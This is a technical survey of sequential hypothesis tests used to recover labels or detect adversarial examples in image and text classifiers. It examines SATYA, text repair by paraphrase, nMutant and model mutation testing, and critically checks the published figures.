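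The Kiefer-Weiss test limits long runs by requiring less evidence as voting continues. Its thresholds, plotted in Fauß and Poor's *Fading Boundaries* (2020), start wider apart than the SPRT's and narrow until they meet. A late decision therefore rests on a smaller lead than an early one, and the user can judge roughly how much to trust the answer from the number of votes. Anderson had already proposed a similar test, with sloping straight lines as thresholds and a maximum number of observations. Fauß and Poor say the Kiefer-Weiss test is more complicated to design and run than the SPRT, and few people use it.

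### What a cap does

The usual, cruder remedy is to stop after some maximum number of observations, whether or not the ratio has crossed a threshold. Wald suggested this, and Fauß and Poor call it the method of choice in practice. They add that the thresholds need hardly any adjustment unless the maximum is very low.

SATYA's cap is tight. Its 2,000 votes are barely more than the 1,917 that the uncapped test takes on average at a share of 0.53. When a run reaches the cap undecided, a simple majority decides. Calculating what happens at several shares gives:

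| True share of the label | Average votes without a cap | Runs undecided at 2,000 votes | Wrong answers with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 575 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.55 | 1,150 | 2% | 0.0004% |
| 0.53 | 1,917 | 38% | 0.4% |
| 0.51 | 5,636 | 93% | 19% |

At a share of 0.53, the capped test is wrong about 0.4% of the time, nearly 4,000 times the nominal rate of 0.0001%. Almost all of these errors come from the undecided runs, about 1% of which end with the wrong majority. At this share, the capped test is effectively no more accurate than a plain majority of 2,000 votes, but it uses fewer votes, about 1,670 on average.

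With the cap, the error rate stays within one in a million only for shares above about 0.553 or below about 0.447, which makes the indifference region nearly twice as wide as the published one. This probably made little difference to SATYA's measured accuracy, since so few of its images had close votes. But the stated limit of 0.000001 applies to the uncapped test, not to the program that Raj and colleagues ran.

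Before choosing a cap, a user can work out how much it could raise the error rates. Wald derived a simple bound, which *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) reproduces. If the user decides undecided runs by whether the ratio is above or below 1, the cap raises the first error rate by at most the probability, under H₀, that the ratio is between 1 and the upper threshold at the cap. The second error rate has a matching bound. Novikov and colleagues give a recursion that computes the exact error rates and the average number of votes at any share. It starts at the cap and works back one vote at a time, combining the outcomes that can follow each possible count, and takes little computing for a cap of a few thousand votes.

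If the number of votes is limited, the SPRT may no longer be the right test. *CC-AOS* (2026) notes that, with a deadline, the value of another observation depends on how much time is left, which the SPRT's constant thresholds don't take into account. The best alternative depends on what the user wants. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a user who wants the highest chance of detecting an effect by the deadline and doesn't care about finishing early. The best test for that user rejects early only if the remaining observations can no longer change the result. With normally distributed data that never happens, so the test is identical to a fixed-size one.

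A majority of 2,000 votes is settled once one label has 1,001, so counting can stop there. Coad calls this a curtailed test. It always gives the same answer as the full count, but the saving is modest. When a label's share of the votes is 0.9, it gets its 1,001st vote after about 1,112 votes on average, while the SPRT stops after 144. Most of the SPRT's saving comes from accepting a small chance that the remaining votes would have reversed the decision.

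All of these calculations assume that the vote share stays constant during a run. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, keep that assumption for the error rates but drop it for the number of votes. They look for the test that makes the fewest errors while keeping its average length within a limit for every possible sequence of votes. If the stopping rule can't use randomness, the best choice is the fixed-size test, because some sequence will always make a variable-length test run to its maximum length.

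A randomized rule can do better. When the votes left in its budget are too few to change the likely outcome, it either stops at once or, with some probability, continues with a bigger budget. For hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3 and an average of 20 votes, this slightly reduced the sum of the two error rates, from about 0.13 to 0.11. But the longest of 100,000 simulated runs took 2,150 votes, so a defender with a hard time limit would still need a cap.

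### Votes in batches

So far we have measured the test's work in votes, as if the computer ran the network on one altered image at a time. Raj and colleagues ran SATYA that way on a single graphics processor (GPU). It finished about 91% of attacked CaffeNet images within 4 seconds, and the slowest took 22 seconds. But a GPU can process many images at once, and a batch often takes little longer than a single image. They say that, with enough parallel hardware, SATYA could be as fast as the underlying classifier.

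The defender can collect votes in batches and compare the ratio with the thresholds only after each batch, without weakening the error guarantee. Any run that ends by accepting H₁ still has a ratio of at least *A*, and the proof of the error bounds requires only that. Batching does use some unnecessary votes, since the ratio may cross a threshold early in a batch.

The time saved, however, is no longer proportional to the votes saved. Suppose a GPU can run 256 votes in about the time it takes to run one. SATYA's cap of 2,000 votes then takes eight batches. For an image with a vote share of 0.9, the SPRT needs 144 votes, about one-fourteenth of the cap, but they take one full batch, so the test finishes only 8 times sooner. An image with unanimous votes needs 115 votes and takes just as long, because it also needs one batch. On hardware that could run all 2,000 votes at once, stopping early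 would save no time.

A defender with many images to label can get the proportional saving back by filling each batch with votes for different images and replacing each image as soon as its test ends. The GPU then stays busy, and every vote saved goes to another image. This doesn't help a system that has to label one image quickly, such as a self-driving car. Such a system would naturally use the largest batch its hardware can run without slowing down and check the test after each batch.

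Batches don't all have to be the same size. *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes* (2022) gives formulas for the error rates and average cost of tests that choose the size of the next group from the current likelihood ratio. Such a test could take a large batch when the ratio is far from both thresholds and a small one when a few more votes would probably be enough to reach one. This helps only if small batches run faster than large ones, which depends on the network and the hardware.

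## Recovering the label of an attacked image

SATYA was the first voting defence to use the SPRT. Raj and colleagues presented it at FPS 2017, a security symposium, where it won the best-paper award. SATYA takes a clean or attacked image and returns a label. It first moves from the image to a nearby point on the decision boundary and samples around that point, whereas plain voting samples around the image itself.

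### Moving to the decision boundary

The best sampling distance for plain voting depends on how deep an image is inside the wrong region, which the defender can't see. A point on the boundary has zero depth, so a single fixed distance should work for every image when sampling starts there.

SATYA works in five steps:

1. It runs the network once and notes the top label and the runner-up, the label with the next-highest score.
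2. It uses the gradient of the network's error to change the image slightly in favour of the runner-up. It repeats this up to 500 times, until the runner-up becomes the top label.
3. The last two images are now on opposite sides of the boundary. SATYA runs the network on the image halfway between them, keeps the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeats this until it has an image on the boundary.
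4. It draws random points at a distance of 200 from the boundary image, with every direction equally likely. For each point, it draws a normally distributed random number for every colour value and scales the whole list to a length of 200.
5. It runs the network on these points one at a time and uses the SPRT, with the settings and cap given earlier, to decide whether the runner-up's vote share is above or below one half.

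SATYA returns the runner-up if it wins and the top label otherwise. A vote for any third label counts against the runner-up.

Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has "dog" as its runner-up label. SATYA walks from the cat region to the boundary with the dog region. If an attacker has already moved the photograph just inside the dog region, "dog" is the top label and "cat" is the runner-up, so SATYA walks to the same boundary from the other side. In both cases, the method works if most of the points around the endpoint are labelled "cat".

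### Why the votes should favour the original label

A flat boundary would defeat both SATYA and plain voting, because the two labels would get about equal votes. SATYA works only if the boundary curves around the wrong region, so that the original label covers more than half of the nearby space. Raj and colleagues draw the wrong region as a thin zone surrounded by the right label, but they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

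Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the boundary's shape near 1,000 images for each of two small networks in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. It bent around the neighbouring label's region more than around the clean image's region. The sign of the average curvature distinguished clean images from those attacked with DeepFool in 93% to 97% of cases.

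A rough calculation shows how little curvature SATYA needs. In *d* dimensions, a random step of length *R* moves only about *R*/√*d* towards or away from the boundary, because its length is spread over so many directions. Over the same step, a boundary with average curvature κ bends away by about κ*R*²/2. If the bending is spread evenly over all directions, then

$$\text{vote share of the original label}\;\approx\;\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa R\sqrt{d}\right),$$

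where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below *x*. For CaffeNet, √*d* is about 393. At SATYA's distance of 200, a vote share of 79%, which is enough to finish in about 200 votes, needs a boundary no more curved than a sphere with a radius of 49,000. That is nearly flat on the scale of the samples, but the large number of dimensions magnifies the effect.

Raj and colleagues might have avoided shorter distances because the test would need more votes. With the same curvature, the formula gives a vote share of only about 58% at a distance of 50, and the test would need around 720 votes instead of 200.

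The same geometry can recover labels without votes. Fawzi and colleagues calculated the average curvature from the network's second derivatives and used it to choose the label. This restored the original label for 92% of images attacked with DeepFool on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

The wrong region around an attacked image seems to be a thin extension of one large region with the same label, rather than the isolated pocket it is usually pictured as. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) looked for paths on CaffeNet between clean images and attacked images to which the network gave the same label. They found one for all 1,000 pairs. Each path kept that label at every point they checked, and the paths were on average only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. SATYA works the same way in either case,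 because it depends only on the shape of the boundary nearby.

### What SATYA recovered

Raj and colleagues took 50,000 images from the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attacked them with DeepFool. They ran SATYA on the clean and attacked versions for both networks:

| | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images: label recovered | 95.76% | 97.43% |
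| Clean images: network alone correct | 73.76% | 78.19% |
| Clean images: SATYA correct | 71.99% | 77.5% to 78.0% |
| Attacked images finished within 200 votes | about 50% | about 80% |
| Attacked images finished within 4 seconds | about 91% | about 98% |
| Clean images finished within 4 seconds | about 70% | about 75% |
| Slowest attacked image | 22 seconds | 27 seconds |

The table gives a range for GoogLeNet because the paper reports SATYA's accuracy on clean images as 77.97% in one place and 77.54% in another.

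SATYA does much better on attacked images than the networks do on clean ones, which looks odd. The explanation is the meaning of "correct", which Raj and colleagues never define. For the attacked images, it can hardly mean the true label of the photograph. If it did, SATYA would have had to give the true label to about 11,000 of the 13,118 images that CaffeNet mislabelled when they were clean. It did so for only 919 of the clean versions.

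"Correct" almost certainly means the label that the network gave before the attack. DeepFool, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it, changes the network's label whether or not that label is right, so restoring a wrong label would count as a success. Raj and colleagues may instead have counted only images that the network had labelled correctly, but the result would still measure how often SATYA undoes the attack. If SATYA restores right and wrong labels equally often, about 71% of the attacked images end up with their true label on CaffeNet and about 76% on GoogLeNet.

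Even these figures are probably too high for new photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured accuracies of 57.4% for CaffeNet and 68.7% for GoogLeNet on images kept out of training, well below the 73.76% and 78.19% in SATYA's experiment. The networks had very likely been trained on the images that Raj and colleagues used. Networks also tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, and SATYA needed fewer votes when the original confidence was high. It would probably need more votes and recover fewer labels on new images.

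The small loss of accuracy on clean images also understates how many labels SATYA changes. Raj and colleagues say that SATYA reports fewer than 2% of clean images as adversarial, but 2% is roughly the net loss of accuracy. On CaffeNet, SATYA replaced 1,808 correct labels with wrong ones and 919 wrong labels with correct ones. It therefore changed at least 2,727 labels, or 5.5% of the clean images, not counting any wrong labels it replaced with other wrong ones. If a changed label counts as an alarm, the claim is wrong for CaffeNet, but it may hold for GoogLeNet, where the same count gives at least 1.6%.

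### What the boundary image and the test each add

Plain voting was already a strong defence against DeepFool. Raj and colleagues compared it with SATYA on 10,000 images, using the best sampling distance they had found for plain voting on each network. Plain voting recovered 93.40% of labels on CaffeNet and 96.55% on GoogLeNet, while SATYA recovered 95.52% and 97.69%. The gain was only one or two percentage points, but it meant about a third fewer errors than with plain voting.

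The boundary image is also less sensitive to the sampling distance. In a test on 1,000 images per network, the two methods recovered these shares of labels:

| Sampling distance | CaffeNet, plain | CaffeNet, boundary image | GoogLeNet, plain | GoogLeNet, boundary image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 97.4% | 6.7% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 96.3% | 8.0% | 97.3% |
| 200 | 58.3% | 95.2% | 33.2% | 97.4% |
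| 500 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| 1000 | 90.8% | 89.6% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| 3000 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 91.0% | 91.5% |

Almost all of the improvement is at short distances, where the samples used in plain voting stay inside the wrong region. On CaffeNet, moving to the boundary makes no real difference at distances of 500 or more, because the samples are so spread out that it hardly matters whether their centre is on the boundary or slightly past it.

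A defender can also choose the distance for plain voting before seeing any attacked images. Cao and Gong used only clean images, and took the longest distance at which voting was still as accurate as the network alone. With 1,000 votes per image, this kept the full clean accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attacks, which had always succeeded against the undefended networks, produced the label the attacker wanted less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Raj and colleagues instead found their best distances for plain voting by trying several on attacked images.

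The SPRT makes label recovery faster. A simple majority of 2,000 votes around the boundary image would return the same label for nearly every image, but the SPRT stopped long before that cap for most images. Raj and colleagues didn't run SATYA with a fixed number of votes, so their experiments don't measure the saving directly.

Besides collecting votes, SATYA has to search for the boundary, and the SPRT can't shorten that search. Each step towards the boundary needs a gradient calculation as well as a run of the network. On CaffeNet, clean images needed slightly fewer votes than attacked ones, with about 55% of the clean images finishing within 200 votes, but they took longer. The search is the likely reason, because DeepFool leaves an attacked image right beside the boundary, while a clean image usually starts further away.

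### How much depends on DeepFool

SATYA can return only the top label or the runner-up. On an attacked image, the top label is the one the attack produced, so SATYA succeeds only if the original label is the runner-up. Since it recovered 95.76% of labels on CaffeNet and 97.43% on GoogLeNet, the original label must have been the runner-up at least that often.

A defender who always returned the runner-up, without taking any votes, would therefore have recovered at least as many labels as SATYA. On clean images, the same rule would replace every correct label with a wrong one. SATYA uses the votes to decide whether to swap the top two labels, so its recovery rate on attacked images is impressive only when considered together with its small loss on clean ones.

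DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the new label scores only slightly higher than the original, which usually ranks second. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that this is why considering two labels works. For other attacks, they suggest a competition among several top labels, which would need a test that can compare more than two, but they didn't try it.

They also describe SATYA as more resilient to the position of the attacked image, because its accuracy varied less with the sampling distance. On CaffeNet, the standard deviation was about 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for plain voting. But every image in the experiment came from DeepFool and was close to the boundary. Pushing the images deeper into the wrong region would have been a better test.

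Related methods did worse against stronger attacks. Fawzi and colleagues' curvature method became less accurate at telling clean images from attacked ones when they doubled DeepFool's changes, and less accurate still when they made the changes five times as large. Cao and Gong found that an attacker who doubled the size of the change could succeed up to 64% of the time against their plain voting on MNIST. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) defeated Cao and Gong's method with an attack whose images keep the wrong label under small random changes.

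SATYA might cope better, because it walks back to the boundary wherever the image starts. But the walk could lead to a different part of the boundary, where the curvature doesn't favour the original label, or the original label might no longer be the runner-up. Raj's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), repeats the DeepFool results for SATYA without adding other attacks. It does test a different method, which measures how far a prediction can be trusted, against FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and adversarial patches.

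### Repairing attacked texts

Label recovery is harder for text, because random changes to the letters produce misspellings and random changes to the words can alter the meaning. In *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead change an attacked text in ways that attackers often use, such as replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing a sentence by translating it into another language and back, hoping that most of the altered copies will get the right label again.

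Their system uses two different networks trained for the same task. It flags a text as adversarial if the networks give it different labels, or if they agree on the label but their confidence scores differ too much. It then generates altered copies of the flagged text, discards any that it would also flag, and counts each remaining copy as a vote for its label. The system runs a separate SPRT for each label that appears. When one of these tests accepts a label, the system returns one of the copies with that label as the repaired text.

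In one example, an attack changed the headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", which changed the classifier's label from business to science and technology. The system paraphrased the attacked headline by translation. It rejected "health" after 275 paraphrases and "entertainment" after 278, and accepted "business" after 627. The run was unusually long, partly because the error limits were only 0.1%. It used nearly all the available paraphrases, since 25 languages, used singly or in pairs, gave at most 650.

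These tests require much more than a majority. In the main experiments, each compared a vote share of 0.96 with one of 0.64, at error limits of 10%. A vote against a label then cancels more than five votes for it, so a label needs about 84% of the votes for the evidence to move in its favour. A correct label with 75% of the votes would usually fail, though SATYA's test would easily accept it.

This strictness may partly explain the results, which are averages over three attacks, three sets of texts and two networks:

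| How the system alters the text | Copies with the correct label | Texts repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for randomly chosen words | 72% | 53% | 59 seconds |
| Synonyms for the most influential words | 71% | 54% | 1 second |
| Paraphrase by translation | 85% | 77% | 122 seconds |

Translation was the only method with an average share of correct copies above 84%, and it also repaired the most texts. For comparison, Dong and colleagues used two spelling correctors, which repaired 18% and 35% of the texts.

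According to the paper's summary, the method repairs about 80% of attacked texts and can take as little as one second, but no single version does both. Translation achieves the higher repair rate but takes about two minutes, while the one-second version repairs just over half.

The repair rates also seem to leave out attacked texts that the system failed to flag, at least for two of the three attacks. For example, one attack produced 149 texts against one of the networks, and the system flagged 88% of them, or 131. The reported repair rate of 70.23% matches 92 out of 131. If we count the missed texts as failures, translation repaired about 66% of the texts from those two attacks, compared with the 79% that Dong and colleagues report.

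False alarms do less harm when a system repairs suspicious inputs than when it rejects them. Between a fifth and a quarter of the texts that the system flagged were clean, which would be a serious problem if a website blocked every flagged text. Dong and colleagues ran the repair step on 1,000 clean news texts that the system had wrongly flagged. One network then labelled 81% of them correctly and the other 85%, slightly below the networks' usual accuracy of 87% to 89% on news texts.

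## Detecting adversarial examples by counting label changes

SATYA and the text-repair system both depend on the right label winning a vote. Detection requires only that an adversarial input's label change more often than a clean input's, so it can work even when the wrong label would still win the vote easily.

### A threshold set from clean images

This kind of detector first runs the network on the original input and records the label. It then runs the network on altered copies of the input, or altered copies of the network on the same input, and counts how often the label differs from the first one. The SPRT works as before, with "changed" in place of "cat".

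The defender still has to decide what change rate counts as suspicious. Wang and colleagues, whose 2018 detector nMutant alters the input, averaged the change rates of 500 clean images and set the threshold at the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for that average. They decided against using attacked images because each attack produces a different change rate, and nobody knows the rate for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The clean rate is fairly stable for a given network, and the defender can measure it in advance.

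The SPRT needs two specific rates, so the defender places one on each side of a threshold θ, at a distance δ:

$$p_0=\theta-\delta,\qquad p_1=\theta+\delta.$$

Accepting *p*₀ clears the input, and accepting *p*₁ raises an alarm. Between the two rates is the indifference region.

nMutant's definition of an adversarial input is broader than the usual one. It covers every input that the network labels wrongly, whether or not anyone attacked it. An ordinary photograph that the network happens to get wrong is a natural mistake, and flagging it counts as a success. This is reasonable for a safety system, since a wrong label can do harm whatever its cause, but it means that an alarm isn't evidence of an attack.

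### Altering the input

nMutant makes small, realistic changes to an image, such as different lighting or a covered rectangle. Wang and colleagues tried three sizes of change. On MNIST, the mildest one changed the labels of attacked images between 37 and 80 times as often as those of clean images. With the largest one, clean images changed label 6.3% of the time and attacked images 17% to 27%, so the ratio fell to roughly three or four. They chose the mildest.

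The attacks included FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, along with a black-box attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target and attacks the substitute. These are the average change rates, and the shares of images that nMutant flagged at its most sensitive setting:

| Images | MNIST: change rate | MNIST: flagged | CIFAR-10: change rate | CIFAR-10: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
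| Clean | 0.13% | 3.6% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| FGSM | 4.9% | 81.0% | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.4% | 96.9% | 54.1% | 56.7% |
| JSMA | 6.9% | 95.0% | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Black-box | 6.0% | 78.7% | 62.0% | 73.7% |
| Natural mistakes | 3.7% | 69.2% | 42.3% | 88.8% |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner images changed label at an average rate of 54%, far above the threshold of about 24%, yet nMutant missed more than 40% of them. The rate must have varied widely between images, with many rarely changing label and others changing almost every time.

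Wang and colleagues summarise these results as 77.4% accuracy on MNIST with an average of 33 alterations per image, and 76.6% on CIFAR-10 with an average of 46.5. These averages cover four sensitivity settings. The CIFAR-10 accuracy and both alteration counts also include the clean images, and without them CIFAR-10 accuracy is about 72%. On MNIST, the clean images needed 85 alterations on average and the wrongly labelled ones about 23. The 77.4% doesn't match any simple average of the published results, though it is close to the 78.1% average without the clean images.

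### Numbers that do not fit the formula

The published counts have a larger problem. nMutant sets the lower hypothesis at κ, the upper end of the clean interval, and the upper hypothesis at (2μ−1)κ, where μ controls the sensitivity. On MNIST with μ at 1.2, the test compares a κ of 0.17% with a rate of 0.238%, at error limits of 5%.

Each label change then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.4. An alarm requires a ratio of 19, which takes at least nine changes (1.4⁸ is 14.8 and 1.4⁹ is 20.7), even if every altered copy changes label. But Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.6 changes for JSMA images and 3.7 for Carlini-Wagner images, and the program flagged nearly all of these images.

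The mismatch with the formula is larger for clean images. An unchanged label lowers the ratio by only about 0.07%, so clearing an image takes about 4,300 unchanged copies in a row, more than twice the cap of 2,000. In the published results, nMutant took an average of 132 copies on clean images, with no label changes. The CIFAR-10 results don't match either. The formula requires at least 149 label changes for an alarm at the most sensitive setting, but the reported averages are between 24 and 27.

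Perhaps the program used hypotheses much further apart than those stated in the paper. To clear an image after 132 unchanged copies, the hypotheses would have to differ by about 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.07. But no single pair of hypotheses fits all the results. The program flagged 81% of the FGSM images on MNIST with an average of 1.5 changes per image, which is possible only if one change could trigger an alarm. If one change was enough, JSMA images could hardly have averaged 3.6. The paper doesn't explain this conflict. The detection rates may well be correct for the program that Wang and colleagues ran, but the stated 5% error limits depend on a formula that can't have produced these counts.

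### Altering the network

The same group then made random changes to the network instead of the image. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where programmers plant small faults in copies of a program, called mutants, to check whether their tests catch them. In model mutation testing, a mutant is a copy of a trained network with a few weights or neurons randomly altered. The group presented the work at ICSE (2019), a software engineering conference.

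The reasoning is the mirror image of nMutant's. Random changes to an image move it relative to a fixed decision boundary, while changes to the network move the boundary relative to a fixed image. In both cases an image near the boundary is more likely to end up on the other side. Wang and colleagues took four ways of altering a network, called mutation operators, from an earlier set of eight:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces selected weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the weights in that layer.
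- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights within selected neurons.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer.
- Neuron activation inverse multiplies the weights of selected neurons by −1.

None of these operators requires retraining. With neuron activation inverse, the main experiments altered only about 12 of the 236 neurons in the MNIST network and about 40 of the 7,914 in the CIFAR-10 network. Some mutants are still much less accurate than the original network, so Wang and colleagues kept only those with at least 90% of its accuracy. They made 500 acceptable mutants for each operator at each mutation rate, which is the fraction of neurons or weights altered.

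On MNIST, an average of 3.9% of the mutants made by neuron activation inverse disagreed with the original label of a clean image. The averages were 28% for Carlini-Wagner images, 33% for natural mistakes, and between 50% and 59% for the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average was 5.1% for clean images and ranged from 22% to 48% for attacks.

With 5% error limits, the SPRT gave these results, where the detection rates and numbers of mutants are averages over attacked images and natural mistakes:

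| Operator | MNIST: detected | MNIST: mutants | MNIST: clean images passed | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: mutants | CIFAR-10: clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation inverse | 96.4% | 74.1 | 89.7% | 90.6% | 86.1 | 74.0% |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 75.5 | 90.8% | 85.5% | 121.7 | 79.3% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 105.4 | 92.9% | 74.8% | 176.2 | 81.6% |
| Neuron switching | 83.9% | 145.3 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 303.0 | 84.6% |

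The operators that detected the most attacks also raised the most false alarms, so part of the ranking reflects only how readily each detector flags any image. Neuron activation inverse flagged one in ten clean images on MNIST and about one in four on CIFAR-10. The 5% error limits don't prevent this because they cover only errors from randomly sampling mutants, and some clean images have label-change rates above the threshold.

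The AUROC compares detectors without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked image has a higher change rate than a random clean one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Neuron activation inverse has a higher AUROC than neuron switching on every CIFAR-10 attack, for instance 0.93 compared with 0.85 on Carlini-Wagner images, so its lead isn't only due to greater sensitivity.

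Wang and colleagues also used the AUROC to compare mutants with nMutant's altered images:

| Images | MNIST: altered images | MNIST: mutants | CIFAR-10: altered images | CIFAR-10: mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.910 | 0.896 |
| JSMA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.973 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.926 |
| Black-box | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.925 | 0.874 |
| Natural mistakes | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.915 | 0.919 |

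Mutants made with neuron activation inverse did better than altered images in six of the ten comparisons. Their advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10 against JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, which make comparatively small, targeted changes to the image. Altering the image worked better against the black-box attack on CIFAR-10, and it doesn't require access to the network's weights.

### Making mutants and running them

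Making an altered image takes almost no time, but making a mutant takes much longer, mainly because the defender has to check its accuracy on test data and discard mutants that fail. On MNIST, making one acceptable mutant with neuron activation inverse took 6.2 seconds, as long as running it on about 8,800 images at 0.7 milliseconds each. On CIFAR-10, making a mutant took 16 seconds and running it on an image took 0.3 milliseconds.

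If the detector made fresh mutants for every image, detecting an average MNIST attack would take more than seven minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest making the mutants beforehand and reusing them. Making 500 takes about 52 minutes on MNIST and a little over two hours on CIFAR-10, but the defender does this only once per network. They say the detector can then judge an image within 0.1 seconds on a single machine. That is consistent with the average attacked image, which needs 74 runs of 0.7 milliseconds each, or about 0.05 seconds.

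The pool also changes the quantity the test estimates to the share of the 500 mutants that disagree with an image's original label. The detector could find that share exactly by running all 500. As with batches of altered images, early stopping saves little time if a GPU can run the whole pool together.

### One decision on MNIST

For neuron activation inverse on MNIST, the average label-change rate on clean inputs is 3.88%. Adding a margin of 0.53 percentage points gives a threshold of 4.41%. The indifference region extends a tenth of the threshold on each side, so the test compares a rate of 3.97% with one of 4.85%.

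A changed label multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4.85/3.97, or 1.22, and an unchanged label by about 0.991. On the logarithmic scale the steps are +0.2007 and −0.0092, so one change cancels about 22 unchanged labels. With 5% error limits, the test stops when the sum of the steps reaches plus or minus 2.944.

If half of the mutants give an attacked image a different label from the original, the log ratio rises by (0.2007 − 0.0092)/2, or 0.096, per mutant on average and reaches 2.944 after about 31 mutants. For a clean image that no mutant relabels, the ratio falls by 0.0092 with each mutant, and the test needs 320 mutants to classify it as clean.

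Applying Wald's equation to other rates, and ignoring overshoot and the size of the pool, gives:

| True label change rate | Average mutants needed | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 320 | Clean |
| 1% | 410 | Clean |
| 2% | 590 | Clean |
| 3.88% (the clean average) | 2,600 | Clean |
| 4.4% | 4,700 | Either |
| 10% | 250 | Alarm |
| 28% | 60 | Alarm |
| 50% | 31 | Alarm |
| 100% | 15 | Alarm |

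The test needs the most mutants when an image's label-change rate is close to the threshold, which is deliberately set near the average rate for clean images. An image with exactly that average rate would need five times as many mutants as the pool contains. Most clean images probably have lower rates, with a few fragile images raising the average, but even an image with a rate of 2% would often use up the pool.

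For attacked images, the calculation gives 26 to 60 mutants, depending on the group's average rate, but Wang and colleagues measured an average of 74. This is probably again because rates vary within each group. An image with a rate of 10% takes eight times as long as one with a rate of 50%, so a minority of less fragile images raises the average considerably.

### When most images are clean

Wang and colleagues briefly acknowledge, among the limitations of their method, that clean images usually need more mutants than attacked ones. For a deployed system, this may be the main drawback. Suppose one image in a hundred is an attack that half the mutants relabel, and no mutant relabels any of the other images. The test then uses about 317 mutants per image on average, almost as many as if there were no attacks, so detecting attacks quickly saves very little computation. Few systems receive the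 kind of traffic for which the average is 74 mutants.

False alarms matter more for the same reason. If 10 of 10,000 images are attacks, a detector with the MNIST accuracies would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 1,030 clean images. With the CIFAR-10 accuracies, it would catch 9 and flag about 2,600 clean images. A person reviewing the alarms would find about 100 clean images for every attack in the first case and about 290 in the second.

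One way to reduce false alarms is to make the detector less sensitive. Wang and colleagues did this by multiplying the threshold by up to 2 on MNIST and up to 3 on CIFAR-10. The detector then passed more clean images, but it missed more attacks and needed more mutants. Doubling the MNIST threshold while keeping the indifference region equally wide roughly halves the evidence in each label change, so the smallest number of changes that can raise an alarm rises from 15 to 30. An image with a 50% change rate would need about 65 mutants instead of 31. Clearing a completely stable image would still take about 305 mutants, so the higher threshold saves little computation on clean images.

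Widening the indifference region reduces the number of labels needed by much more. With 5% error limits, clearing an image takes roughly 1.5/δ unchanged labels, where δ is half the region's width. If the defender tests 5% against 25%, 13 unchanged labels are enough for a clean verdict and two changes can be enough for an alarm. However, the error limits then don't apply to images with rates between 5% and 25%, and some attacked images are in that range. On CIFAR-10 the average rate for the black-box attack was only 22%. Wang and colleagues placed both hypotheses near the clean average so that the detector could catch unfamiliar attacks with low rates. That choice is defensible, but it means the detector needs more labels to clear every clean image.

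Gentler mutations have a similar drawback. Neuron switching on MNIST changed the labels of clean images only 0.89% of the time, which puts the threshold at 1.24%. Because the indifference region is a fixed fraction of the threshold, it becomes very narrow. Classifying an image as clean would then take about 1,170 mutants even if its label never changed, but the pool has only 500. Reaching a verdict in such a case requires a rule for undecided runs, which the printed algorithm doesn't include.

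The printed algorithms for nMutant and model mutation testing also share a flaw that particularly affects clean images. They calculate the likelihood ratio only when a label changes. If an image's label never changes, the program never compares the ratio with either threshold, so it can't classify the image as clean, no matter how many mutants it tests. For an image with a change rate of 1%, the ratio would typically cross the lower threshold after about 410 mutants, but the program wouldn't check it until the next label change, about 100 mutants later.

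As with checking only after each batch, the error bounds still hold for the verdicts the test does reach. The fix is to move the comparison outside the branch that handles label changes, so that it runs after every vote. The program behind nMutant's results probably did this, because it cleared MNIST images that averaged zero label changes.

### Smaller networks that disagree more

Each mutant is as large as the original network and takes about as much computation to run. *GGT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation needed for each vote. Its method, graph-guided testing, replaces the mutants with versions of the network that have had most of their connections pruned.

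The method uses a random graph to choose which connections to keep. In the experiments, the graph had 64 nodes, each linked to three others. Each layer of the network has channels, which are separate streams of information, and the method divides these among the 64 nodes. It then keeps the weights between two channels only if the graph links their nodes. This removes about 95% of the connections, since each node keeps 3 of 64 possible links. Each new graph gives a network with different connections, which Chen and colleagues retrain to recover most of its accuracy.

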